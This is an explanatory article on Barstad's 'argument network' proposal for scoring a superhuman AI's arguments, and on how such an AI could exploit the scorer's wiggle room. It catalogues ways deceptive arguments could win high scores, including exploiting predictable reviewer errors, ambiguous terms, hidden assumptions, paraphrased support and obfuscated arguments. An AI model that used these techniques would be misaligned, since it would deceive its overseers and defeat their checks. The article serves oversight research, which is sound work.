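# Wiggle room in a fixed scoring function: how an AI that writes arguments can exploit its scorer

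## What is an argument network, and how would it be scored?

An argument network is an argument split into small linked steps, in which the conclusions of some steps serve as assumptions of others. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. Suppose an AI far more capable than any human produces a piece of code, or a design for another AI, with a long argument that it is safe to run. Perhaps nobody could follow all of that argument, and the AI may not care whether it is true. Tor Økland Barstad proposed that the AI cut the argument into pieces small enough for a careful person to judge one at a time. A scoring function, or scorer, would then turn predictions of those judgements into a single number for the whole network, using a rule that stays fixed while the AI tries to score well. A high score should mean that people can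 trust the conclusion.

Barstad published the proposal on 13 December 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk. LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment*, an index of plans in which AI does much of the alignment work, lists it along with two of his earlier posts, from June and July of that year. They belong to a series, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, about whether people could start with an unaligned superintelligent system and end up with an aligned one. The series is partly contingency planning, in case such a system arrives before anyone has solved alignment, and partly a search for extra assurance in case someone believes they have solved it.

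Barstad intended the plan for hypothetical systems with superhuman abilities, not for the AI of 2022, and it has no known implementation. He describes his gut feeling as cautious optimism but does not think success is guaranteed, and he wants people to explore the plan alongside other approaches.

Barstad also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI can divide its case into pieces and that a smart person can review each piece by itself. He assumes that the AI tries as hard as it can for a high score on every request, and that software can predict, accurately and without overconfidence, how particular people would respond. He calls this last assumption non-trivial and discusses it at length. He offers almost no support for the assumption about effort and leaves how to ensure it as an exercise for the reader.

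### Nodes, links and templates

An argument network is made of nodes, each of which is either an assumption or a single step of inference. An assumption node holds one proposition, which a reviewer can accept or reject. A step node holds a list of assumptions, a conclusion, and the reasoning that should lead from the assumptions to the conclusion. The reviewer of a step judges only whether the conclusion follows, so they can approve the step even if they think its assumptions are false. Reviewers judge the truth of those assumptions at other nodes.

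Two nodes are linked when the conclusion of one is an assumption of the other. The network records these links explicitly, so that a program can trace what depends on what without understanding the text. It also records where different nodes use the same term in the same defined sense. Each proposition should look like an ordinary sentence, but with an explanation of any term that needs one, marked clauses, and a stated referent for every pronoun, so that the grammar permits only one reading.

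A strict scorer can also prescribe the form of each step. Barstad suggests a short list of templates, each describing one type of argument and the only permitted way to present it. His toy example is a syllogism with three blanks: an entity belongs to one category, everything in that category belongs to a second, and therefore the entity belongs to the second. Filling the blanks with "Socrates", "human" and "mortal" gives the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. An AI that uses this template chooses only those three names, so it can't add a leading phrase or a flattering example.

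Two such steps make a small network. The conclusion that Socrates is mortal can be used in a second step, along with the new assumption that mortal things are perishable. The network then has five nodes: three assumptions (Socrates is human, humans are mortal, mortal things are perishable) and two steps. The proposition that Socrates is mortal links the steps, and it doesn't have to be assumed because the first step supplies it to the second.

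Barstad's advice on templates is to ask what the rules should allow before asking what they should forbid. He compares the AI to a magician, who can fool almost anyone, including other magicians, when free to use any prop, but has a much harder job with one specified ball, one specified cup and one hand. His rules of thumb are that fewer templates are better than more, tight ones are better than loose ones, and none should serve only a single narrow topic. However, tighter rules reduce what Barstad calls reach, the number of questions a high-scoring argument can settle in either direction.

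Syllogisms about Socrates can't show that a computer program is safe, so Barstad sketches other kinds of node. One asks whether a piece of code fits a described pattern, and another contains a fragment of the proof that there is always a larger prime number. Reviewers might also approve a rule of inference once and let a computer apply it any number of times. The most powerful device he mentions is indirect argument. For example, instead of proving Pythagoras' theorem within the network, the AI could write a theorem-proving program, argue node by node that the program is reliable, and then point to its output. This matters for feasibility because reviewers only have to follow some argument that the answer is right, not the reasoning by which the AI reached it.

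### Why judge nodes in isolation, and why predict the judgements?

Barstad wants reviewers to judge each node as independently of the rest as possible. For example, a network might argue for P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. No reviewer would give an opinion on P = NP. Even at the last node, where the claim appears as a conclusion, the reviewer would judge only whether it follows from the listed assumptions. Ideally the reviewer would not know what the network as a whole is about, which would also keep their view of its conclusion from affecting their verdict on a step.

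Even a small node might take 30 to 60 minutes or longer to review, because the reviewer must first learn what the terms mean and then think the step over more than once. Barstad accepts that checking some code this way could take people far longer than writing it themselves.

Humans would never do most of that reviewing. Instead, the scorer uses assessment predictions, which are a system's forecasts of how a given human reviewer would judge a node or answer a question about it. Barstad's later draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, gives the clearest account of why, although he has since labelled it outdated and half-finished. (Debate is a scheme in which two AIs argue before a human judge; factored cognition means breaking a hard question into parts that people can work on separately.) The draft first considers asking a superintelligence for mathematical proofs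 and giving them to mathematicians, which is a bad idea because it exposes human readers directly to a possibly hostile system. It then has software predict what the mathematicians would say. But nobody can easily test a prediction about an entire proof, which might take years to read, or more than a lifetime. The draft therefore splits the proof into steps that a person can evaluate in one sitting. This makes it practical to compare some forecasts with real verdicts, and the forecasts can still cover proofs too long for anyone to finish.

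Prediction would also let the operators ask how a particular person would answer under particular conditions, such as with a minimum thinking time or after a reminder of the errors people commonly make with that type of step. They could do this for thousands of nodes without tiring anyone.

Testing a forecast means showing the node to somebody, which is the exposure that the forecasts were supposed to avoid. Barstad would begin with nodes that humans wrote, or with innocuous content such as pure mathematics. He would keep the test reviewers away from the internet and the AI's operators for a limited period. He would also run several predictors built on different principles and trust them only where they agree. These measures lower the risk, but an excellent record on human-written steps doesn't show that a predictor can forecast reactions to steps that a superhuman system composed to win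 agreement. Barstad acknowledges this problem and says there may be large regions where people would be unwilling to run the experiment at all.

Isolation can also hide faults. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* acknowledges that a concept may look sound in one node and show its faults only when compared with its use in another. It proposes having adversarial AIs look for questions that draw on several nodes at once and would make a reviewer notice the faults. That seems sensible, but it reduces the isolation, and the draft does not work out by how much.

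### What the scorer may count

Barstad lists ingredients for an algorithm but does not write one down. He would let other AIs help combine the ingredients within limits that people set.

The score depends first on whether reviewers are predicted to accept an assumption or agree that a conclusion follows. It also depends on how confident the reviewers and the predictor are. A reviewer who says they would expect to be wrong at most 1% of the time when this confident gives more information than one who just says yes. Reviewers could also rank several claims by how sure they are of each. With such answers, a scorer can set a threshold and accept only steps about which people would be very confident.

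The scorer can give more weight to reviewers who are harder to fool. Barstad proposes finding them by using the predictors to estimate how easily each person would accept claims that contradict one another, which does not require anyone to know the right answers. Even the resistant reviewers will sometimes accept a bad step, but he hopes that such steps leave a statistical trace. If fewer than 0.1% of these reviewers disagree on most nodes but 1% disagree on one, that node stands out even though 99% still agree. These figures are Barstad's illustration, and no one has measured whether misleading steps leave such a trace. Predictions about the trusted reviewers also become harder to test as the group gets smaller.

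Other questions concern the node's clarity and form, such as whether the box lays out exactly one step of inference, whether the list contains every assumption the argument relies on, and whether the reviewer still sees several plausible meanings of "number" after reading its definition. Barstad introduces such questions to deal with a network whose pieces are individually fine but wrongly joined. A simple program can measure other properties, such as the length of a step or the number of nested clauses in it, without a real or predicted reviewer. In the version that *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* describes, one node that breaks an absolute rule reduces the entire network's score to 0, while breaking a softer rule only lowers the score.

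The score would also depend on the shape of the network. A long chain has many places to slip in an error. A conclusion that rests on many assumptions can fail in more ways, and one with several separate lines of support is safer than one that fails when a few supporting claims do.

To turn node scores into a network score, Barstad offers a sketch in three steps:

1. Give each node a score, and derive from it a percentage chance that the node is wrong.
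2. Estimate how far the nodes depend on each other. If two nodes make the same inference in different words, an error in one implies an error in the other.
3. Run a Monte Carlo simulation, which means many random trials. In each trial, mark every node right or wrong according to its chances, and check whether the right ones are enough to carry the conclusion.

The natural score is the share of trials in which the conclusion survives. The estimate of dependence between nodes strongly affects this score. If a line of support has five nodes, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five hold with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With a second five-node line that is fully independent of the first, the conclusion fails only if both lines fail, so it survives with probability 1 − (1 − 0.77)², or about 0.95. But if the second line only rewords the first, the probability stays at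 0.77. A scorer that mistakes the paraphrase for independent support will score the network at 0.95 instead of 0.77, so an AI trying to score well has an incentive to supply paraphrases.

Deriving a step's chance of error from its node's score also requires care. The score predicts reviewers' agreement with the step, so it reflects the chance of error only to the extent that reviewers reject bad steps.

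### A toy scorer

Barstad's ingredients are too loosely specified for arithmetic, so the later sections use a much cruder rule, invented for this reference and no part of his proposal. Each node *i* gets a number *aᵢ*, the predicted share of reviewers who would agree with it. If any *aᵢ* is below 0.95, the network is void and scores 0. Otherwise the score is the product of all the shares:

S = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

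A score of 0.80 or more counts as high.

A network of ten nodes at 0.98 each scores 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, and passes. Ten nodes at 0.97 score 0.74, and the network fails. The Socrates network above, with five nodes at 0.99, scores 0.95. The floor on each node applies separately from the product. Nine nodes at 1.00 and one at 0.94 have a product of 0.94, which is high enough to pass, but the node at 0.94 is below the floor and voids the network.

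Small differences in agreement make large differences in how long an argument can be:

| Predicted agreement per node | Most nodes a high-scoring network can have |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.97 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 223 |

A long argument therefore needs steps that almost nobody would dispute. This fits the proposal's aim that every piece be sturdy, but the toy model otherwise represents the proposal poorly. It counts all reviewers equally and ignores questions about form. It also treats every network as a single chain, so an independent second line of support lowers the score by adding nodes, when it should raise it. The model is useful because anyone can work out by hand what passes.

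Neither the toy rule nor Barstad's longer list contains a term for whether the conclusion is true. Truth can affect the score only if reviewers would object to the steps that a false conclusion needs. The AI that writes the network is rewarded only for the network's score. An operator gives it a claim to support, and it searches for the highest-scoring network for that claim. Given the opposite claim, it searches just as hard. If it can find high-scoring networks for both claims, the scorer has what Barstad calls wiggle room. He says this AI has an incentive to include deceptive argumentation wherever deception scores better.

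## What does it mean for a scoring function to have wiggle room?

To show that a scoring function has wiggle room, Barstad describes a demonstration in four steps:

1. Fix the scoring function in advance.
2. Ask an AI for a high-scoring network that argues for a claim, x.
3. Ask for a high-scoring network that argues for not-x.
4. Check that the AI succeeded at both.

The scorer has to stay the same for both requests. If the operators changed it in between, they would learn only that different scorers favour different conclusions, which Barstad treats as another kind of wiggle room. The claims don't have to be exact opposites. "This program prints only 3" and "this program prints only 4" would also work, because at most one of them can be true.

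Terms must have the same meaning in both argument networks. One might contain an argument that a program is safe because it never crashes, and the other an argument that it is unsafe because it leaks passwords, and both could be right. Each network includes definitions of its terms, so software can at least check that the definitions match.

### Failing visibly

One of Barstad's goals for the scheme is what he calls failing visibly. Suppose nobody can tell whether a piece of code is safe by reading it. The AI gives the operators one network for "safe" and another for "not safe", and both score 0.90. The operators still don't know whether the code is safe, but they know that the scorer gave 0.90 to an argument for a falsehood, because one of the two conclusions must be false. To learn this from a single network, they would already have to know whether the code was safe.

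The pair also helps locate the fault. If every assumption were true, every step valid and every link correct, both conclusions would be true, which is impossible. So if one network has eight nodes and the other has twelve, either at least one of the twenty nodes is wrong or the AI linked good nodes incorrectly, even though the scorer accepted every node and link.

The failure is visible only if the AI tries equally hard both times, as Barstad assumes it will. An AI could protect a weak scorer by submitting a strong network for x and a poor one for not-x. Barstad would therefore give the AI an incentive to expose contradictions. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* he says that systems that try their hardest on every request would be trivial to obtain with unlimited ability to train them, but he doesn't know how hard it would be in reality, with a deadline.

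He also describes a version in which one AI attacks another's work. The attacker receives a finished network, builds its own high-scoring network, and merges the two, combining nodes with identical content. It succeeds if the merged network contains high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions, at least one of which was in the original. Another AI can then attack the merged network in the same way. The attacker can target intermediate claims as well as the final one. In the Socrates example, it could leave alone the final claim, that Socrates is perishable, and argue against the intermediate claim that he is mortal.

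### A small example: is 97 prime?

Barstad illustrates the idea with a rule much simpler than any scorer for argument networks. The AI must produce a list of integers whose product is 97, and the list counts as an argument that 97 is not prime. For 91, the list 7, 13 would be a good argument, because a prime's only positive divisors are 1 and itself.

The list 1, 97 also has the right product. It satisfies the rule as written but defeats its purpose, since every whole number is the product of 1 and itself.

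There is also a good argument for the opposite claim, that 97 is prime. If 97 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be at most the square root of 97, which is about 9.8, so it is enough to divide 97 by the primes up to that point. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 1, 2 and 6, so 97 is prime. If the operators accept both this kind of argument for "97 is prime" and a list with the right product for "97 is not prime", their requirements have wiggle room.

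Requiring every integer in the list to lie strictly between 1 and 97 closes the gap, because 97 has no divisors in that range and so no list can pass. The rule is still useful, since the corresponding rule for 91 accepts the list 7, 13.

Looking for contradictions doesn't catch every bad argument that the loose rule accepts. The rule accepts the list 1, n for all 99 whole numbers from 2 to 100, of which 25 are primes and 74 are not. For the non-primes the conclusion is true, so no contradiction appears, although 1, 91 is as worthless an argument as 1, 97. Someone who tested the rule only on non-primes would find no wiggle room.

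The repair was easy because mathematicians have an exact definition of a prime, and the loose rule had left out part of it. Nobody has such a definition of a trustworthy argument that some code is safe, so Barstad wants AIs to look for contradictions, which can expose a gap in the rules even if nobody knows what the complete rules would be.

### Wiggle room and reach in symbols

Barstad defines wiggle room and reach in words, but they are easy to write as formulas. Let M(x) be the highest score that any network arguing for x can get from the fixed scorer, and let t be the score that counts as high. There is wiggle room on x at threshold t if

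min(M(x), M(not-x)) ≥ t

This means that the weaker side still scores high. The claim is within reach if

max(M(x), M(not-x)) ≥ t

This requires only the stronger side to score high. The scorer's reach is the share of claims that are within reach, and the share with wiggle room measures how widespread the problem is. Here are four claims with invented scores:

| Claim | M(x) | M(not-x) | At t = 0.80 | At t = 0.90 |
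|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | within reach | within reach |
| B | 0.88 | 0.85 | within reach, wiggle room | out of reach |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | out of reach | out of reach |
| D | 0.95 | 0.81 | within reach, wiggle room | within reach |

At a threshold of 0.80, three of the four claims are within reach, but two of them have wiggle room, so only claim A has a single high-scoring side. At 0.90, two claims are within reach and neither has wiggle room. Raising the threshold puts claim B out of reach and leaves claim D with one high-scoring side instead of two. The scorer is then consistent on D, but it may still favour the false side.

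On these numbers, a threshold of 0.86 would be better than either. The stronger sides of A, B and D still reach it, but the highest score on any weaker side is 0.85, so there is no wiggle room. Relying on this threshold would not be reassuring, however, because the two sides of B are only 0.03 apart, and a fifth claim with scores of 0.89 and 0.87 would bring the wiggle room back.

Low wiggle room is of little use without reach. A scorer that gives every network 0 has no wiggle room, but it is useless. Barstad would look at both when comparing scoring functions, and he thinks reducing wiggle room may also reduce reach. For example, if networks may use only terms with very little ambiguity, many questions become impossible to argue about. He can imagine low wiggle room being achievable in mathematics and computer science but hard to achieve elsewhere.

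Strict rules don't always reduce reach, because reach counts claims, not arguments. Pythagoras' theorem has hundreds of known proofs, and a scorer could reject nearly all of them without putting the theorem out of reach. Barstad similarly says it may be enough for a very small fraction of arguments to work as argument networks. Unfortunately, a rule that blocks 99.9% of the misleading arguments for a false claim also doesn't lower M for that claim if the best one survives.

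### Other measures

Barstad elsewhere suggests defining a high score relatively, such as at least 80% of the score any other possible output would get. The best score in the table is 0.95, so the threshold would be 0.76, and the same claims would have wiggle room as with a threshold of 0.80. A relative threshold adjusts to a scorer that gives everything low scores, but it can drop too low. If the best possible network scored only 0.30, a network scoring 0.24 would count as high, even though there seems to be little reason to trust it.

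The result also depends on which outputs are compared. If the comparison includes only the networks for and against the same claim, C has wiggle room too, since 0.60 is about 86% of 0.70. Every claim is then within reach by definition, because the better side always meets a standard based on its own score. A fixed threshold seems more useful for deciding which conclusions to trust.

Both definitions give a yes or no for each claim, which may not be very informative at first. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad imagines the operators discovering that an AI can convince mathematicians of pretty much anything, one step at a time. He admits that this discovery alone would not help them much, but they could then change a rule and see whether contradictions become harder to build. He suggests measuring this by, among other things, the number of argument steps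 a contradiction needs.

The toy scorer shows why this number could matter. Suppose an AI can reach each of two contradictory conclusions with ten nodes at 0.98. Both networks score 0.82 and pass. The operators then raise the minimum score for a single node to 0.99, so the AI has to replace its doubtful steps with smaller ones that reviewers would accept more readily. If each network now needs 30 nodes at 0.99, every node still passes, but each network scores 0.74 and fails.

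The count has two limitations. A rule that triples the length of misleading arguments might also triple the length of good ones, which would reduce reach too. The shortest contradiction an AI has found may also not be the shortest that exists.

### Does a contradiction exist, or can an AI find it?

M(x) is a maximum over every network that anyone could write, and nobody can try them all. Even the Socrates template, which leaves almost no freedom, allows too many. If each blank can hold any of 1,000 names, a chain of five steps has one entity and six categories to fill, so there are 1,000⁷, or 10²¹, possible chains. A program that checked a billion chains per second would need about 32,000 years to check them all.

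Operators therefore see only the best score that an AI has found so far, which can be lower than M(x) but never higher. Finding high-scoring networks for both sides proves that the scorer has wiggle room, but finding one for only one side does not rule it out. Suppose 0.40 is the best score that today's AI has found for the weaker side of claim A, and a better AI later finds a network for that side that scores 0.83. Claim A then had wiggle room at 0.80 all along, since the scorer has not changed.

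Barstad sometimes asks whether contradictory high-scoring networks are possible, and sometimes how hard they are to construct. The difficulty seems more important for deciding whether to trust an AI's arguments today, because a misleading network that no AI can find will not mislead anyone. But the relevant AI is the strongest one that will ever write arguments for this scorer, because a test with a weaker AI could miss contradictions that the stronger one finds easily.

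To save computation, Barstad would also let AIs bet on scores without building the networks. An AI might bet, with more than 99.97% confidence, that it could write a network that scores at least 88.2% for a given claim. Other AIs could bet against it, and the rules would penalize overconfidence. Such bets might estimate what a full search would find, but they are still forecasts about what particular AIs can do.

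### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) apply this framework to AI safety by treating the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier.

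Argument systems (unrelated to argument networks) have a weaker guarantee, because they are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that an argument system can allow "proofs" of false statements, as long as finding them takes an exorbitant amount of computation.

The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation gives a formal definition in which the verifier must reject every sufficiently long false statement with probability at least one half, whatever the prover does, as long as the prover runs in polynomial time. A prover runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The guarantee usually depends on cryptography, and a prover powerful enough to break it might get an invalid proof accepted.

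Cryptographers can also state the guarantee in terms of search. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* uses the condition that it must be hard to find a false claim together with a proof that the verifier accepts. Such pairs may exist, but an attacker with limited time should almost never find one. A scorer would be in a similar position if it had contradictions that no AI could find. However, cryptographers can name the mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve, and nobody has identified such a problem for Barstad's scorer.

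Soundness also depends on which claims are false, which is just what the operators of Barstad's scheme don't know. For a fixed scorer, the four properties compare like this:

| Property at threshold t | What it requires | Does testing it require knowing which claims are true? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | M(y) < t for every false claim y | Yes |
| Completeness | M(y) ≥ t for every true claim y | Yes |
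| No wiggle room | min(M(x), M(not-x)) < t for every x | No |
| Full reach | max(M(x), M(not-x)) ≥ t for every x | No |

A sound scorer has no wiggle room, because either x or not-x is false, and the false one must score below the threshold. If both x and not-x score high for even one claim, the scorer is unsound. But a scorer with no wiggle room can still be unsound. If it also has full reach, exactly one side of every claim scores high, and that side may be the false one.

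Proving soundness outright would be better, but human judgement makes this difficult. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical results assume a computation specified in exact mathematical terms. They model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. They cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that interactive proofs cannot work for all computations that use an oracle. The intuition is that if the outcome depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer and saves no work. An argument network that is one long chain has the same weakness, because one bad node breaks it.

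Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, their protocol against polynomial-time provers needs on the order of 100 questions to the oracle and a constant number of rounds of messages. Their protocol against provers with unlimited computing power needs more rounds for deeper computations, and more questions when answers depend on longer sequences of earlier answers. An argument network with many independent lines of support might also tolerate a few wrong judgements, but these theorems don't cover a scorer that predicts what reviewers would say.

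Randomness is another advantage that the verifier in an interactive proof has over a fixed scorer. If a false statement has a one-half chance of passing a check, the verifier can repeat the check 20 times with fresh random questions, and the chance of passing them all is about one in a million. Rerunning a fixed scorer on the same network adds no such protection because it uses the same predictions and rule, so a misleading network that passes once will keep passing.

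## How can a bad argument get a high score?

Several parts of a scorer can fail, and each failure lets through a different kind of bad argument. The examples below use the toy scorer, with its floor of 0.95 for each node and its pass mark of 0.80 for the product. The agreement figures are hypothetical.

### Steps on which people err predictably

A bad step can pass even if the software works perfectly. Suppose a network includes the assumptions that a scanner flags 99% of programs that leak passwords and 1% of those that don't, and that it has flagged a particular program. The next step is the conclusion that this program very probably leaks passwords. That doesn't follow unless leaks are fairly common, though many people would accept it. If one program in 1,000 leaks, then out of 100,000 programs the scanner flags 99 that leak and 999 that don't, so a flagged program has only a 9% chance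 of leaking. If 97% of reviewers would accept the step, and the predictor forecasts this exactly, the node clears the floor. With five other nodes at 0.99, the network scores 0.92.

Asking more reviewers wouldn't help, because most of them would make the same mistake for the same reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, describes the errors of human raters in general as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in *AGI Ruin*. An AI that knows these regularities can look for arguments that exploit them.

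Barstad mostly agrees, and his magician analogy is partly a reply. Magicians have a huge number of tricks, but he thinks the tricks rest on far fewer general techniques, so a few good rules could block many of them. People are also predictable in what they get right. An AI that understands human error could therefore help write rules against it, and Barstad would reward separate AIs for proposing scorers with low wiggle room.

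For the scanner, such a rule might allow inferences from test results only through a template that has a blank for how common the fault is. An honest argument that lacks this figure could no longer use the scanner. Raising the floor to 0.98 would also exclude the bad step, along with every sound step that only 97% of reviewers would accept. The analogy helps Barstad only if there are few ways to mislead careful reviewers. Nobody has established that, and the AI he has in mind would be far more inventive than a magician.

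### Wrong predictions about unfamiliar arguments

Sometimes the reviewers would judge a step correctly, but the predictor gets their judgment wrong. Suppose only 60% of reviewers would accept a step, but the predictor estimates 98% because its training included few steps of that kind. If the step is one of ten nodes in a network, all with predicted agreement of 0.98, the network scores 0.82. A correct prediction for that one node would have voided the network.

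Operators can't safely show reviewers every kind of node, so Barstad wants predictors that stay accurate where nobody tests them. He proposes "Bayes-games", in which AIs bet on how people will answer questions and can bet against each other's forecasts. Overconfident bets lose points, and shorter programs score higher. He illustrates the second rule with a program that computes the area of a square and will be tested only on sides between 3.2 and 4.77. A dishonest programmer could make it return 43 for a side of 10 and still pass every test. But the exception takes extra code, so the program would score lower than one that just multiplies the side by itself. Operators could also make the tested range smaller than it needs to be and see whether the predictions change.

 

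Human reactions have no formula as short as the one for a square, so the analogy is weak. Barstad accepts that pressure for short code could sometimes even make a predictor fit the tested cases at the expense of the untested ones.

He would also let the score depend on whether a node looks like something a smart human could write. Like his rule of trusting forecasts only where different predictors agree, this favours familiar arguments. The AI then can't establish claims that only an unfamiliar argument can support, and people may want a superhuman AI most for those claims.

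### Words that change meaning between nodes

A word can more easily change meaning within an argument when reviewers see each node in isolation. Suppose one node concludes that a program sends no customer records to outsiders, and its reviewers take "outsiders" to mean people without an account. Another step concludes from this that the records stay confidential, which is reasonable if "outsiders" means everyone outside the company. The network's definition of the word allows both readings. With three nodes at 0.99 each, the argument scores 0.97, although any account holder can read the records.

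*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the same problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, it proposes saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and because the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, it can't tailor its definition to fit.

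Barstad suggests asking reviewers whether a definition has several plausible readings, and whether their verdict depends on which one they use. Definitions could also list examples that fall inside and outside a term. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* adds a penalty for ambiguous terms and compares them to wood in a skyscraper, which builders can use in places but shouldn't use for the whole building. Most of the reasoning would use precise terms, and perhaps a single node would connect them to a looser one. Questions about what is fair or harmful may have no precise version, in which case they either couldn't be answered or would depend almost entirely on that one node.

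### False, missing and loaded assumptions

The scorer has to catch a false assumption at the assumption's own node, and it won't if nearly everyone believes the assumption. For example, 98% of reviewers might think that a popular sorting function keeps equal items in their original order when it doesn't.

A missing assumption has no node. A step might go from "the program refuses logins after midnight" to "nobody can log in at 1 a.m.", which holds only if the server's clock is right. Most reviewers would fill in that condition without noticing. A loaded assumption contains much of what the network is supposed to show. For example, "A competent team's review finds every serious fault" takes most of a safety argument for granted, though it may sound like common sense. If reviewers overlook these problems, a network of four nodes at 0.98 each scores 0.92.

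A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argued that people hold wrong beliefs in sets and use some of them to explain away the contradictions that the rest cause. If so, reviewers who share a mistaken outlook might accept a whole set of false assumptions.

Barstad would ask reviewers whether the list contains everything the step relies on, and whether they would take a given clarification for granted if nobody stated it. The scorer could also count the assumptions. But under the toy rule, full disclosure lowers an argument's score. If a sound four-node argument has to state eight background assumptions, also at 0.98, it has 12 nodes and scores 0.78, so it fails. The scorer could make an allowance for assumptions that nobody would seriously dispute, but then the AI would have a reason to disguise loaded assumptions as undisputed ones.

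### Faulty links between sound nodes

A network can consist entirely of good nodes and still be a bad argument. One step might conclude that a program halts on every input in a test set, while another assumes that it halts on every input. If the AI treats these as the same claim and links them, the network seems to prove more than it does. The toy scorer has no term for links, so ten nodes at 0.99 score 0.90 even if the links between them are bad. Links can also form a circle, as when a log is considered reliable because a monitor checks it, and the monitor is considered reliable because the log shows no faults.

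Software can catch both problems by requiring identical wording at the two ends of a link and rejecting circles. The AI would then need an extra step from "every input in the test set" to "every input", which reviewers would probably reject. Barstad would also ask reviewers whether the statement in one box is the conclusion of the argument in another. These checks reduce reach only slightly, since a sound network needs at most a few more nodes to translate between wordings. This seems the easiest route to close.

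More subtly, every claim in an argument can be correct while the claims together are misleading. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater who had to challenge a single claim couldn't address this, so they added a question about which answer was better given everything in the round. An argument network could include a similar question, but its reviewers would have to look at several nodes together.

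### A proved conclusion that answers a different question

Suppose operators ask whether a program can destroy customer records. The AI provides a network showing that the program never runs the database's delete command. That conclusion is true, every link is correct, and the network's five nodes, at 0.99 each, give it a score of 0.95. But the program can still destroy the records by overwriting them with blanks.

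The argument's fault is that its conclusion doesn't match the request, and the toy scorer doesn't check for that. Asking for a network that supports the opposite conclusion wouldn't expose the mismatch either, because the program really doesn't run the delete command. Computer-checked proofs have the same weakness. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* says that part of the challenge is to make sure the objects in the proof correspond to the statements they are meant to represent.

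Barstad's draft would put this correspondence in its own node. Reviewers might consider whether a program that never changes or removes a stored record could still destroy customer records, and whether their answer would hold under every reasonable reading of the words. The draft also suggests using safe tasks to test software that interprets human requests. The tasks would fail if the software's interpretations were less robust than the AI said. One such task would chain many interpretations together so that small errors build up.

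The loss of coverage mostly affects broad requests. Reviewers may agree on what counts as changing a record, but there may be no precise statement that 95% of them would accept as showing that a program acts in its customers' interests.

### Errors that are not independent

Separate paths to a conclusion should protect it against a single mistake. Suppose there are three paths, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three paths fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the conclusion has 99.9% support. If the same mistake would make all three fail, support is only 90%, the same as with one path.

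Partial overlap is also damaging. The table keeps each path's total chance of failing at 10% but varies how much of it comes from a mistake that would bring down all three:

| Chance of a shared mistake | Support from three paths |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% |

A 1% chance of a mistake shared by every path makes total failure more than ten times as likely. Adding paths barely helps, because if the chance of a shared mistake is 5%, even ten paths give only a 95.0% chance that at least one succeeds.

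Paraphrases are a fairly obvious case of shared error. A shared error would be harder to notice if a code audit, a set of tests and a computer-checked proof all relied on the same faulty compiler, because their texts may have little in common. Barstad wants software to estimate such dependence but doesn't specify a method for finding a hidden common cause. A cautious scorer could give no credit for extra paths unless the AI shows that they are independent. A claim whose best path has 90% support would then stay at 90%, and couldn't be accepted if operators required 95%.

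An argument can also score too high if its claims are treated as independent when they can't all be true. Barnes and Christiano consider a dishonest argument that works only if claims A and B are both true. The honest debater knows that one of them must be false, but not which. Giving each claim a 50% chance of being true and multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero. Their solution is to let the debater say that B has a 0% chance of being true if A is true.

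### Obfuscated arguments

Not knowing where the error is can be a much bigger problem in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the flaw.

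A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that the debaters can't factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably identify a false one, because anyone who could would be able to factor the number.

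Splitting the argument further makes spot checks almost useless. A product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor below its square root. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the range below the square root into a million intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor of the product. Only one of those million claims is false, so a judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, every claim the judge checked would be true, just as in an honest argument.

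Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than following the proof that the test works. They were more worried by the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them that nobody could distinguish from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 nodes each when less than half expanded, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence at the final nodes to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

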